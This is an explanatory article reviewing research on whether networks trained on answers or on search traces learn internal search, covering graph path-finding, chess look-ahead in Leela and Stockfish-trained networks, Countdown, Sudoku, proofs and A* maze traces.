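Yang and colleagues trained one network only on the moves of a maze-solving program, and it learned nothing that carried over to new mazes. But training rewards any computation that produces the right answers, and if the problems are varied enough, the simplest computation that works may be a search. Researchers have tested this mainly on path-finding in graphs and on chess, where they know the right answers and can make sure the training data contain no record of how anyone found them. Most of the networks are small or play only one game, so these experiments can show what training on answers can produce, but not whether language models trained on human text plan ahead in the same way.

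### A shortcut in star-shaped graphs

A graph is a set of points, called vertices, joined by edges. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) designed a graph problem with only one real decision. Several arms of equal length lead from a start vertex, and the goal is the last vertex of one arm. The network reads the edges in random order, along with the start and goal, and has to write out the path between them. A small example has the edges 7→5, 4→9, 1→8, 4→7, 9→2 and 4→1, with start 4 and goal 5.

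The path is 4, 7, 5. Choosing 7 is the only decision, because every later vertex has only one outgoing edge. Working backwards makes even this decision easy, since the only edge into 5 comes from 7.

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained networks on 200,000 such graphs. The networks learned the training examples perfectly, but on new graphs of the same shape they did no better than random guessing. With five arms, for example, they chose the right one about a fifth of the time. This happened with a small transformer (the type of network behind nearly all language models), a larger one already trained on ordinary text, and Mamba, a network of a different design.

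The cause is a shortcut the network learns because, during training, it predicts each vertex with the correct earlier vertices in view. Once it can see 4 and 7, it can predict 5 by looking up the edge that starts at 7, without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unintended cues. After the network has learned the cheat, it can learn more only from predicting the first step of each path. On a long arm, it has to get every backward step right before that prediction improves. If an arm takes five backward steps and the network could learn any of ten operations for each, only one combination in 100,000 works.

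To check this explanation, the researchers gave trained networks a random first vertex and let them continue. The networks nearly always followed that vertex's arm to its end, whether or not it led to the goal. When the researchers reversed the paths, so that the networks wrote the goal first, even networks trained from scratch solved the problem. Hiding the earlier vertices during training also helped on some of the easier graphs, although in most cases the networks then couldn't learn even the training examples.

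The network goes wrong at the first step, which it never learned to choose, so these are not the compounding errors described in imitation learning theory. Solutions to the four-number puzzle are weak training data in a similar way, because only the few tokens that choose 7×8 are hard to predict.

Bachmann and Nagarajan suspected that the same thing would happen in harder tasks, such as writing a story whose backstory the author has to plan before the opening conflict. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, found that small changes to the training can remove the failure. One is to put the goal at a random point along the arm instead of always at the end. The shortcut still works as well as before, but the training set now includes easy problems. A goal one step away takes a single lookup, and a goal two steps away takes only one more. Mixing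 arms of different lengths, training on branching trees and hiding some of the earlier vertices also worked. Frydenlund argues that each of these changes breaks the problem into parts that a network can learn one at a time.

None of the changes kept working as the arms became longer or more numerous, even though the largest graphs Frydenlund planned to try had only five arms. The results also depended on details unrelated to planning. With a fixed set of training examples and other settings close to the original ones, random goals worked in only 3 of 20 runs. In another experiment, the networks had to begin by matching each arm's first vertex with its last, which requires following edges but not choosing between arms. They learned the task in only 4 of 80 runs. Frydenlund concludes that the hard part is following a chain of edges internally, not planning. The difficulty must lie in learning,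 because Frydenlund's earlier paper, *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024), had already shown that a transformer of this kind can represent a solution.

### A search from every vertex at once

In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) gave networks graphs of many shapes, each with a start and a goal, and asked only for the next vertex on a path to the goal. This is the same problem as finding the next step in a simple proof. Suppose Alice is a mammal, and the rules include "If Alice is a mammal, then Alice is warm-blooded" and "If Alice is warm-blooded, then Alice can shiver". The next step towards proving that Alice can shiver is that she is warm-blooded.

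The difficulty of a problem depends on its look-ahead, which is roughly how many steps a solver must look along the branches to tell the right one from the wrong ones. The researchers compared three training sets:

- The naive set consisted of random graphs. Most had a look-ahead of one or two, and larger values were exponentially rarer.
- The star set used star-shaped graphs with varying numbers and lengths of arms.
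- The balanced set contained every look-ahead equally often, and the researchers built its graphs so that simple rules of thumb would not help.

Each network had only six layers and was trained on 883 million examples, with graphs of up to 41 vertices. The network trained on the naive set did badly on larger look-aheads, even some that occurred in its training data. The one trained on stars did reasonably well on balanced graphs but worse on naive ones. The one trained on the balanced set was almost perfect on all three sets.

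Saparov and colleagues then worked out how the successful network did it. In a transformer, every token has its own activations, and a mechanism called attention copies information between tokens at each layer. The network used the token for each vertex to store which other vertices can be reached from there. Suppose vertex 1 is the start, 9 is the goal, and the graph consists of two branches, 1→3→5→7→9 and 1→2→4→6→8. An idealized version of the algorithm would fill in these sets for the two possible next vertices:

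| After layer | Reachable from 3 | Reachable from 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | 5, 7 | 4, 6 |
| 3 | 5, 7, 9 | 4, 6, 8 |

In the first layer, each vertex stores its direct successors, so 3 stores 5, 5 stores 7, and 7 stores 9. In the second layer, 3 copies 5's set, which adds 7. In the third, it copies 7's set, which adds 9. The goal is now in the set for 3 and not in the set for 2, so the next vertex is 3. Because each vertex copies a whole set rather than a single vertex, the range can double with every layer, from one step to two, then four, then eight. Saparov and colleagues call this path merging.

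They tested this account by changing individual attention weights and parts of the input, then tracing which changes affected the answer. Across 2,000 graphs, path merging explained almost all of the answers they examined from the trained networks. When they applied the same method to an untrained network, they did not find path merging.

A network trained only on answers developed an internal search. It extends every branch and compares the results with the goal, but unlike a person, it never drops a branch early. The search is also retargetable, because any vertex can be the goal and most of the merging is the same for every goal. This answers the weaker question about reasoning for one narrow task, but it doesn't support a yes to the stronger one, since a person tracing the same graph would follow a branch or two at a time.

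The search did not extend far beyond its training. A network trained on look-aheads of up to 12 also handled 13 and 14, but nothing larger. Six layers of perfect doubling would reach further, but the network often merged smaller sets than it could have. Saparov and colleagues point out that the training problems did not require larger merges, because the network had more layers than it needed to solve them.

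Larger graphs were a more serious obstacle. With the network's size fixed, the share of runs that learned the training set fell almost to zero as the graphs grew. Bigger networks didn't solve this. On graphs of up to 31 vertices, Saparov and colleagues found no pattern linking a network's size to how much training it needed. Training networks to write out their search step by step didn't solve it either. Most of their networks let every token see the whole input, but a version in which each token saw only what came before it, as in a language model, had the same trouble.

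They conclude that future transformers will not learn this task by standard training. That is a large extrapolation from such small networks, and they accept that much larger ones might behave differently. Frydenlund suspects that search over artificial graphs is hard for reasons that don't apply to other kinds of search, partly because the vertices are arbitrary numbers with no meaning to help connect them.

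### Working backwards through a tree

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a six-layer transformer on trees with 16 vertices, each with at most two children. The network read the edges, the root and a goal at the end of one branch, and learned to write the path from the root to the goal. After training on 150,000 trees, it wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new ones.

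The network starts at the goal and works upwards. Its first layer adds each edge's parent to the token for its child. Each later layer finds the edge that ends at the current vertex and moves to the parent, so the network can climb five edges before it writes anything. If the goal is further away, the network also climbs from several other vertices at the same time, stores those partial paths at other tokens and joins them up. When that isn't enough, it uses a rule of thumb and checks which of the current vertex's children are dead ends.

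Brinkmann and colleagues tested the climbing with a causal intervention: they took two trees that had the same vertex at a given distance above the goal, and swapped the outputs of the layer that should have reached it. If that layer only finds the vertex, the swap should change nothing, and for paths of up to five edges it changed almost nothing. On longer paths, the last two layers also did something else.

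This network also saw the correct earlier vertices during training, as Bachmann and Nagarajan's did. But looking up an edge is less useful in a tree, because when a vertex has two children, the network must still choose between them. Most paths contain several of these choices at different distances from the goal, and the ones nearest the goal are easy. Frydenlund's explanation would therefore predict that the trees are learnable even though the stars are not.

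It is debatable whether this counts as search. Every vertex in a tree has only one parent, so a network that works backwards never has to choose between candidates. It has found an approach that makes search unnecessary, as good problem-solvers often do. In Saparov and colleagues' graphs, several edges could lead to the same vertex, so a network working backwards would still have had to choose.

Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, proved how far ahead a transformer can look in principle. For any number of layers k from three upwards, some transformer can check before each step whether the goal is within

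$$1 + 2^{k-3}$$

steps. Six layers reach 9 steps and ten layers reach 129. The range grows because each extra layer doubles the distance the stored sets cover, much as in path merging. However, Ma and Sojoudi designed these networks themselves. Their proof about learning covers only a two-layer network that trains on written records of a search, with its first layer already in place. Whether training on answers alone would ever produce the deeper networks is a separate question, and Saparov and colleagues' results suggest that on large graphs it often would not.

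### Looking ahead in chess

Chess is a harder test, because nobody can solve it with one simple algorithm. Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a search program. The program follows many lines of play from the current position and returns most often to the moves that look best. The network's policy output guides which moves the program tries, and its value output estimates who will win from each position the search reaches. The engine plays the move the search has visited most.

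According to Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, these visits are also what the policy learns from. If N(a) is the number of visits to move a, and p(a) is the probability that the policy gives to it, the loss for one position is

$$-\sum_a \frac{N(a)}{\sum_b N(b)} \log p(a).$$

Suppose the search makes 800 visits, of which 600 go to one move, 150 to another and 50 to a third. Training then pushes the network's probabilities for those moves towards 75%, 19% and 6%. The counts summarize the search but leave out every line of play it examined, so the network is copying the search's result. Copying the counts is useful because they usually improve on the network's own first guess.

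The network can also choose moves without the search program, in a single pass through its 15 layers. In this form, it reaches a rating of more than 2600 on Lichess. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied it this way, using 22,500 puzzles that it solves and a weaker version doesn't. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn has to take it, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The network is given only the starting position. If it looks ahead, its activations should contain information about the rook's move to h4, which is the third move, counting both players' moves.

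Leela's network has one token for each square of the board, so the researchers could test this square by square. They slightly altered a position so that a different move became best, then copied the activations for one square from the altered position into the original. In the tenth layer, copying the activations for the square of the third move lowered the odds of the correct move enough to turn a probability of 50% into 13%. Apart from the squares of the first move and the alteration, the other squares had much smaller effects, even when the researchers counted only the most influential one in each puzzle.

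They also found an attention head, a unit that copies information between squares, that often carries this information from the square of the third move back to the square of the first. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, removing the link between those two squares, one number among about 1.5 million, was enough to cut a probability of 50% to 18% or less. Other heads follow the movements of particular pieces and seem to compute what a piece could do from its future square.

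Finally, they trained a probe to read the third move from the activations. It predicted the square where the move would end with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. Since the interventions show that the network uses what the probe reads, this is good evidence of look-ahead. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers could describe the algorithm well enough to replace it with a simpler one that plays the same moves. They also chose complicated puzzles that the network solves, so the results don't show how often it looks ahead in ordinary positions.

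Jenner and colleagues examined only the best line of play. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended their tests to longer lines and to positions with two good first moves. Information about the fifth move clearly affected the network's choice in some kinds of position but hardly affected it in others. The seventh move, the player's fourth, was close to the limit of the network's look-ahead. In 609 puzzles where the network was about evenly split between two first moves, disturbing the square of a later move in one line often made it favour the other. This suggests the network compares two lines, which is closer to search than following one.

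But the mechanisms depended heavily on the type of position. The head that Jenner and colleagues had identified mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved and checkmate was near. Cruz says the experiments can't settle whether this is planning or sophisticated pattern matching. A network could store many attacking sequences and recall the rest of one when it recognizes the start. It would then have information about future moves without working out their consequences each time.

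In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) broke down more of Leela's computation and described its reasoning as parallel. This fits what the graph studies found. A network with a fixed number of layers can't try one line after another, so it has to process any lines it compares in parallel.

*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) studies Maia, a chess network that predicts the moves people make at a chosen skill level. As the level rises, Maia relies on deeper layers to process knight forks, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once. Using deeper layers doesn't necessarily mean more look-ahead, though. Jenner and colleagues give this type of attack as an example of a tactic a network could play simply by recognizing the arrangement of the pieces.

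### When the network finds a move and doesn't play it

Sandmann and colleagues determined which move Leela's network would choose if it stopped after each layer. The choices improve with depth, from a rating of about 1,000 after layer 5 to about 2,270 at the end. But in many puzzles, the network ranks the right move first in a middle layer and a different move first by the last layer. In the November 2026 version of their paper, they collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 solved puzzles that met the same difficulty standards.

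Sandmann and colleagues repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on these puzzles to check whether the right move had ranked first by luck, without the network looking ahead. All three tests gave similar results to those for solved puzzles, although the effects were somewhat smaller. The probe, for example, reached 79% here and 90% on solved puzzles. The network also continued correctly when the researchers played the first move for it. In 97% of cases, its value output rated the position after the right move above the one after its own choice.

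In 87% of these puzzles, the solution involves giving up material, but the network usually plays a quiet move instead. The later layers increasingly favour safe moves, though in 63% of the forgotten puzzles the right move still ranks first just before the last step of the computation. To test whether this preference for safe moves caused the failures, the researchers shifted the activations in a late layer so that the network gave less weight to its opponent's threats. It then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

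This is strong evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the failures, but the 71.7% probably overstates how many solutions the network had found and then suppressed. Most of the right moves in these puzzles are aggressive, so pushing the network towards aggression would raise its score even if it hadn't looked ahead. On a broader set of 10,000 puzzles, the network with the same shift also solved 34.4% of those it had not solved at any layer, and failed 129 that it had solved before.

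When the researchers ran Leela's search on the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93.1% of its visits went to the right move. The training target would therefore have favored that move, and the network would have learned to play it if these positions had come up in training. They most likely never did, and the network applied a habit that works well in ordinary games. A network can therefore give a wrong answer even after doing useful reasoning, and its output may not follow the look-ahead found inside it.

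### How much of a chess engine a network can copy

Another chess network learned from Stockfish, a conventional engine. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind took the positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move. This gave them 15.3 billion estimates. Their largest transformer, with 270 million weights, learned to predict these estimates and then played the move it rated highest.

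The network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess. Only 1.33% of the test puzzles started from positions in the training set, so memorization can't explain its results. But it remained clearly weaker than the engine it had learned from, and Leela's policy network is also much weaker without search. The ratings behind these two comparisons come from a tournament between programs and are not comparable with ratings against people.

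| Player | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind network, no search program | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish, the source of its training data | 2711 | 99.8% |
| Leela's policy network, no search program | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela with 400 steps of search | 2858 | 99.6% |

A 412-point rating gap means the DeepMind network would score about 9 points in 100 games against Stockfish. Larger networks did better: puzzle scores rose from 88.9% with 9 million weights to 95.4% with 270 million. Ruoss and colleagues don't know whether still larger networks would close the gap. Adding layers without adding weights helped only up to about 16 layers. If the network was using its layers to look further ahead, this may have been the limit of what it could learn, but the researchers didn't examine its activations.

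The network also had trouble finishing games that it was winning easily. If one move led to checkmate in three moves and another in five, it might rate both as certain wins. Because it had no memory of its earlier choices, it could switch between the two plans and complete neither. The researchers had to let Stockfish choose in these situations. A program that searched for checkmate would not need this help, since it could check that each move brought checkmate closer.

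The results also depended on what the network copied. Among smaller networks, one trained on Stockfish's estimate for every legal move solved 83.3% of the puzzles, while one trained only on the best move in each position solved 65.7%. Most of this difference seems to come from the number of examples, because each position provides about 30 estimates but only one best move. Even so, few written sources include estimates of how good each rejected option was.

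### From looking ahead to searching for any goal

A search has to compare alternatives as well as look ahead along one line. Leela's network looks ahead in many puzzles and shows signs of comparing alternatives in some. There is no evidence that it is retargetable, because the goal in all of these experiments was to win at chess, and a network trained for only one goal can build that goal into every judgement it makes. One test would be to give the network a different goal, such as forcing the opponent to win, and see whether it could find the moves without retraining.

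The networks trained on graphs come closer because their input includes a goal that varies from problem to problem. But the goal is always to reach a particular vertex. Nobody asked these networks to avoid a vertex or find the longest route, and they could search only about as far as their training problems required.

Networks learned to search instead of relying on shortcuts when the training problems made the shortcuts fail and also included enough easy cases to learn from. Saparov and colleagues' balanced set met both conditions. Their naive set is probably more like ordinary text, in which problems that need many steps of look-ahead are presumably much rarer than those that need one or two. The successful networks were also trained on an enormous number of examples with correct answers, whereas a person might encounter a few hundred puzzles of a given type.

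Path merging also needs somewhere to store its results. Each vertex of a graph already has its own token in the input, as does each square of a chessboard. In the four-number puzzle, the input contains only 2, 3, 7, 8 and the target, 50. The 36 first moves lead to positions such as 15, 2 and 3 or 56, 2 and 3, which have no tokens that could record whether they can lead to 50. A network might pack several positions into the activations of one token, but with more numbers in the puzzle it would soon run out of room. If the network wrote the positions down as it went, each would have its own token.

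## Does training on written records of search teach a model to search?

Developers can get a model to write out its search by showing it examples. People seldom record their failed attempts, but a search program can record every position it visits, and developers can train a model to reproduce that record. Yang and colleagues did this for mazes in 2022 with a specially designed network. Others have since done it with ordinary language models, whose answers usually improve a great deal. Researchers disagree about why. The model may have learned to carry out the search, or the extra text may help for reasons that have little to do with its meaning.

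### Learning from a program's dead ends

In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) used Countdown, the four-number puzzle with a target that changes from problem to problem, here between 10 and 100. They wrote twelve simple search programs. Some were depth-first, following one sequence of operations until it failed and then backing up. Others were breadth-first and kept at most five of the new positions each position led to. All of them chose and discarded positions using a rule of thumb, such as how far the sum of the remaining numbers was from the target. The programs often discarded the right path this way, so they solved only 57% of the 500,000 training problems.

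In one of the examples, the target is 18 and the numbers are 74, 24, 36 and 44. A breadth-first program tries five first moves, then extends each of them in five ways, writing down the remaining numbers every time. It then returns to the position with 30 and 12 left, subtracts, and writes that 18 equals 18. The trace lists 30 positions before the answer, while a record of the solution alone contains only three operations.

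Gandhi and colleagues trained a model with 250 million weights from scratch on all 500,000 traces. They trained another on a correct three-step solution to each of the same problems. On new sets of numbers, the model trained on traces solved 51.27% of problems, compared with 25.73% for the model trained on solutions, even though only about 285,000 of the traces reached an answer.

They had also kept a tenth of the targets out of training, and the trace-trained model had a similar lead on those. The model is therefore retargetable in a narrow sense, since it can search for a number that was never a training target, as long as the number is within the range used in training and the task is still arithmetic.

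The model also rarely made errors in exploring positions (0.8%), so when it wrote that it was moving to an earlier position, it generally did continue from there. It made about two arithmetic mistakes per trace. The search programs used code for arithmetic and the model didn't, which may be why it scored slightly below their average.

The traces left out the programs' estimates of which positions were promising, so the model had to infer them from the order in which the programs visited positions. The model's searches didn't closely match those of any one program. The positions it visited overlapped most with those of a depth-first program, at 0.57 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

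Gandhi and colleagues then trained the model further on its own attempts. In one version, they collected 100,000 of its successful searches, fine-tuned the model on them and repeated the cycle, which added about five percentage points after three rounds. In another, they used reinforcement learning with a reward based on correctness and length, which added about six. The resulting models solved about 36% of 10,000 training problems on which the original search had failed, though another of the twelve programs might have solved the same problems. The models also solved about 4% of 10,000 problems that none of the twelve could solve, so they went slightly beyond the programs they had learned from.

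Much of the difficulty is in finding the first operation. In *Guided Stream of Search*, Moon, Park and Song (2024) gave a similar model the correct first operation as a hint, and it solved 73% of the problems. Given the first two operations, it solved 92%, which is lower than one might expect with only one left to find. They then inserted correct steps into the model's failed searches and trained it on these corrected searches. This improved accuracy by 13%, and reinforcement learning brought the improvement to 20%.

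### When repeated guessing does better

Gandhi and colleagues' comparison was uneven in one respect, because a trace of up to 4,096 tokens can test dozens of positions, while the model trained on solutions got a single attempt of a few lines. In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of training using equal amounts of computation. For Countdown, they trained models with 17 million weights either on the traces of a depth-first search program or on only the solutions from those traces. The solution-trained model could make many separate attempts at each of 200 test problems and got credit if any was right.

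Length matters to the cost because each new token has to take in all the earlier ones. Qin and colleagues estimate the cost of writing T tokens as

$$C(T) = L\left(aT + d\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}\right),$$

where L is the number of layers, d is the width of the network and a is the fixed cost of processing one token in one layer. With the dimensions of their Countdown model, a trace of 4,096 tokens costs as much as about 23 attempts of 256 tokens, although it is only as long as 16 of them. On this basis, the solution-trained model did better on Countdown at every budget.

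The results of the two Countdown studies are consistent. At full length, Qin and colleagues' trace-trained model solved 102 of the 200 problems, or 51%, almost exactly the same share as Gandhi and colleagues' much larger model. The studies differ in what they compared these models with. A model that is right a quarter of the time on its first guess will do much better with twenty guesses, provided there is a way to pick out the right one.

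In this experiment, an outside program picked the correct answer out of the solution-trained model's attempts. When Qin and colleagues instead took that model's most common answer, its score fell to about what it got with a single attempt. The program was therefore doing part of the search, as in Tree of Thoughts. The trace-trained model generated candidates, checked them against the target and backtracked by itself.

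The trace-trained model also inherited the program's weaknesses. On problems where the depth-first program reached many wrong endings before succeeding, the model tended to as well, and for a given number of mistakes the two solved largely the same problems. The solution-trained model solved most of its problems within ten attempts, including some on which the program had made far more mistakes. Solution-trained models kept improving with size, but trace-trained models didn't improve between 3 million and 144 million weights, since even a perfect imitation of the program would fail on 43% of problems.

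The model trained on search traces struggled on the same problems as the program. This lowered its score, but it is good evidence that the model had learned the program's method. If it had found its answers without using the traces it wrote, there would be no reason to expect it to struggle where the program did. The solution-trained model had a different pattern of successes on the same problems.

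Training on a mixture of 32 search strategies helped, but repeated guessing was still hard to beat. Qin and colleagues had more success with a depth-first trace that left out one step of the search, so that the model had to do that step internally. The model solved 124 of the 200 problems. Some of the gain may have come from fitting more of the search into 4,096 tokens, but the model must have worked out the missing steps in its activations, so a model can evidently do part of a search internally and write out the rest.

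The result was reversed on Sudoku, where the model trained on search traces beat repeated attempts. Qin and colleagues used hard boards with about 20 of the 81 cells filled in. Their program combined guessing and backtracking with seven techniques that people use, and it solved 98% of the puzzles, so its search traces were worth learning from.

The researchers also offer search depth as an explanation. A Countdown solution has three operations, while the Sudoku boards have 50 to 60 cells to fill. If each choice has an even chance of being right, an attempt with three choices succeeds one time in eight, and starting again takes little work. An attempt with twenty choices succeeds about once in a million, so returning to the last sound position is far better. To test this, the researchers joined two Countdown problems, which made the search deeper. The solution-trained model's lead shrank and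 sometimes disappeared. When they filled in ten more cells on the Sudoku boards, which made the search shallower, the trace-trained model's lead narrowed too, although only the larger of two model sizes showed this clearly.

Reinforcement learning on problems the trace-trained Countdown model had already seen then raised its score to nearly 70%, above the 57% of the program it had copied. Its mistakes also matched the program's less closely than before. After reinforcement learning, the solution-trained model solved 82 of the 200 problems on its first attempt, but even before that it could solve all 82 within 64 attempts. Its attempts also became so similar that extra ones added little. Learning to backtrack apparently gave the trace-trained model something that reinforcement learning could improve.

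### Proofs in which the steps are the answer

A program can check a Countdown solution without checking how the model found it. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with A\* Post-Training* (Opedal, Re and colleagues, 2026) uses a task in which the written steps are the answer. The model has to prove a statement from given facts and rules, and it gets no credit if any step the proof needs is wrong.

Their traces come from A\*, a search algorithm from 1968. At each point, A\* extends the position n with the lowest value of

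$$f(n) = w(n) + h(n),$$

where w(n) is the cost of getting to that position and h(n) is an estimate of the cost still to come. For these proofs, cost means the number of levels of deduction. If h is always zero, A\* works outwards evenly from the facts, which makes it the same as an older method called Dijkstra's algorithm. If h is perfect, A\* goes nearly straight to the goal. Every line of the trace gives the facts used, the rule and the conclusion, so a program can check it.

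Opedal and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 models with about 1 billion and 3 billion weights on written records of search. Before this training, the models scored close to 0% even with worked examples in the prompt, and they often invented rules. On ProofWriter, a set of fairly short proofs, the 3-billion-weight model reached 93.5% at best after training. DeepSeek-V3.2, a far bigger model, scored 79.6% with examples in its prompt. The 93.5% score apparently came after some reinforcement learning, but the 3-billion-weight model had already overtaken DeepSeek-V3.2 through imitation alone.

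A harder set of problems had proofs five to ten levels deep, with four to eight branches leading away from the starting fact. On these problems, training on traces with the perfect estimate led to poor accuracy, and training on traces with no estimate led to the best accuracy. Opedal and colleagues conclude that the perfect estimate is hard to learn when there is a lot to search, and they expect more data would help.

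The result resembles the two-box example from imitation learning theory, in which the demonstrator knew where the prize was. A program with a perfect estimate has already computed the distance to the goal, so its trace shows the right choice of branch but not the reasons for it. An uninformed search wastes effort, but a model can work out each line of its trace from the lines before it, so such traces may be better training data for a model that has to learn to search. Published solutions are more like traces made with a perfect estimate, because their authors knew how the problem would turn out.

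When Opedal and colleagues added reinforcement learning on ProofWriter, accuracy rose with every reward they tried. Rewarding only correct proofs raised it most, while rewards based on A\* produced searches with less wasted effort. But on the harder problems, the 3-billion-parameter model was most accurate when it had only been trained to imitate traces.

Kim, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers in the Dark*, isolated one part of search, choosing which position to explore next. An outside program supplied the new positions and a noisy score for each one the model visited. Qwen3-8B, an existing language model, did about as well as random choice, and worse in its reasoning mode. Small transformers trained on traces of standard search methods learned to approximate those methods, with some signs that they could handle deeper trees than those in training. Fine-tuning on traces also improved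 Qwen3-8B, so at least in this abstract setting, training on records taught a part of search that pretraining had not.

### Swapping the traces

None of these scores shows that a model uses its trace to find the answer. This question arose with Searchformer, which Lucas Lehnert and colleagues trained in 2024 on A\* traces of mazes and other planning puzzles. It did better than similar models trained only on solutions, and it eventually wrote shorter traces than A\* on the same problems. Lehnert and colleagues considered this an improvement on A\*. Kambhampati and colleagues question that claim because A\* is already provably optimal. The shorter traces might just leave out steps.

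In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod, Kambhampati and colleagues (2025) checked the traces themselves. They trained networks with about 380 million weights from scratch on 500,000 mazes, each 30 by 30 cells. Every training example gave the maze, the A\* trace and then the path from start to goal. Each line of the trace either added a cell to the list of places to explore or removed one, and gave the two costs that A\* uses. A program replayed the traces the networks wrote and rejected any with an illegal step.

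They then swapped the traces between mazes, so that each maze came with a well-formed trace of a search through a different maze, followed by the correct path for the original maze. If the network needs the trace to find the path, this should ruin its performance.

On new mazes of the same kind, a network trained with no traces solved 10.0%, one trained with correct traces solved 79.9%, and one trained with swapped traces solved 83.3%. The swapped-trace network never wrote a valid trace. On another type of maze, which can contain loops, the gap between swapped and correct traces was much larger, with 89.1% solved after training on swapped traces and 56.2% after training on correct ones. Valmeekam and colleagues repeated this experiment with different starting weights and a different shuffle of the traces, and found the same pattern.

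They also tested whether the network trained on correct traces had learned A\* itself, and found that it had learned something narrower. In one experiment, the training mazes all needed traces of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens. The network solved 67.8% of new mazes in that range, 35.0% of those that needed up to 4,000 tokens and 16.2% of those that needed up to 4,500. If errors had built up at a steady rate, both of the lower figures would have been around 50%. In another test, the researchers gave a network 100 grids with the start and goal in open space, which A\* handles with almost no searching. The network solved five and often kept writing until it reached its limit of 32,000 tokens.

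Reinforcement learning that scored only the final path didn't make the traces more meaningful. The swapped-trace network's accuracy rose from 83.3% to 99.5%, but it still wrote no valid traces. On the mazes with loops, the correct-trace network's accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of its correct answers that came with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The reward didn't depend on whether the trace followed the rules of A\*.

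### What the extra text might be doing

Kambhampati and colleagues, who object to reading a trace as an account of how the model reached its answer, suggest thinking of it as an addition to the prompt. For a task T, there may be some extra text A for which

$$P(\text{solved} \mid T + A) > P(\text{solved} \mid T),$$

and training teaches the model to write such text. Nothing requires A to make sense to a person. They call this idea speculative, and their claim is only about what the text means to a reader. They accept that it helps the model, and they have no objection to research on how.

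They also describe a study of question answering in which models fine-tuned on incorrect intermediate steps gave correct final answers more often than models fine-tuned on correct ones. In related work, traces from DeepSeek-R1 were the most useful for training other models, but people rated them the hardest to follow.

*LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations: Structure, not content, is what matters!*, a 2025 study led by Dacheng Li, is often cited on the same side. The researchers fine-tuned a language model on long traces from a stronger model. It still improved a great deal when the traces contained many wrong calculations, while shuffling or deleting steps did much more harm. But the structure of a trace includes trying something, checking it and going back, which is much of what search involves. The model had also learned mathematics in pretraining, so it could have picked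 up the habit of checking from the traces and relied on its own arithmetic.

Kambhampati and colleagues also cite Dualformer, a successor to Searchformer that was trained on A\* traces with some steps removed. Dualformer is weaker evidence than the swapped traces, because the remaining steps still described the right maze.

The experiment with swapped traces is good evidence against reading the trace as a report of the network's reasoning, but it is also evidence that the network does substantial reasoning that the trace doesn't show. A trace of a different maze contains no information about the one to be solved. A network that still solves 83.3% of new mazes must be working out most of the route in its activations rather than guessing, with some help from the part of the path it has already written.

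The extra tokens might provide room for that reasoning. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, researchers at New York University showed in 2024 that strings of dots could work in place of a readable chain of thought. Each additional token gives the network another set of activations to store partial results, such as which cells connect to the goal. But because each token passes through the same number of layers, meaningless tokens let the network do more in parallel without letting it do more steps in a row. For a longer sequence of steps, the network has to write results into the text and use them when producing later tokens. Path merging, the method Saparov and colleagues found in their graph networks, works on many points in parallel, so extra room may be especially useful for mazes.

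The swapped traces could instead have helped during training. To predict them, a network has to learn which cells are neighbours and how the costs change from one cell to the next, and this knowledge is useful in any maze. Training a network on the same mazes with dots in place of the traces would help distinguish between these explanations.

### When the content does matter

Valmeekam and colleagues describe the link between valid traces and correct answers as loose, which seems too strong for familiar mazes. When the network trained on correct traces solved a maze of the kind it had trained on, its trace was valid 97.7% of the time. They count anything below 100% as evidence that validity is an unreliable guide, which is a demanding standard. A more useful measure is how often the network succeeds without a valid trace. Their published figures imply that it did so only about 10% of the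 time across the three types of maze without loops. This is what we would expect if the network used the trace, but it doesn't prove that it did, because difficult mazes may cause errors in both the trace and the answer.

Relying on the trace could also explain why the network trained on correct traces did worse on the mazes with loops than the one trained on swapped traces. If a network takes its path from the trace, one bad line among thousands can make the answer wrong, while a network that ignores its trace is unaffected by errors in it. Across all the test mazes, the first error was a malformed line in nearly a third of the correct-trace network's outputs, compared with less than 5% of the swapped-trace network's.

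Valmeekam and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a pretrained model, on 50,000 of the mazes without loops. For this experiment, they put the traces into ordinary English. The table compares the fine-tuned model with the networks they trained from scratch, on familiar mazes and on an unfamiliar type with long corridors and few branches.

| Training examples | New network, familiar mazes | New network, long corridors | Qwen3-8B, familiar mazes | Qwen3-8B, long corridors |
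|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trace | 10.0% | 0.0% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| Correct traces | 79.9% | 54.0% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Swapped traces | 83.3% | 52.6% | 98.0% | 76.6% |

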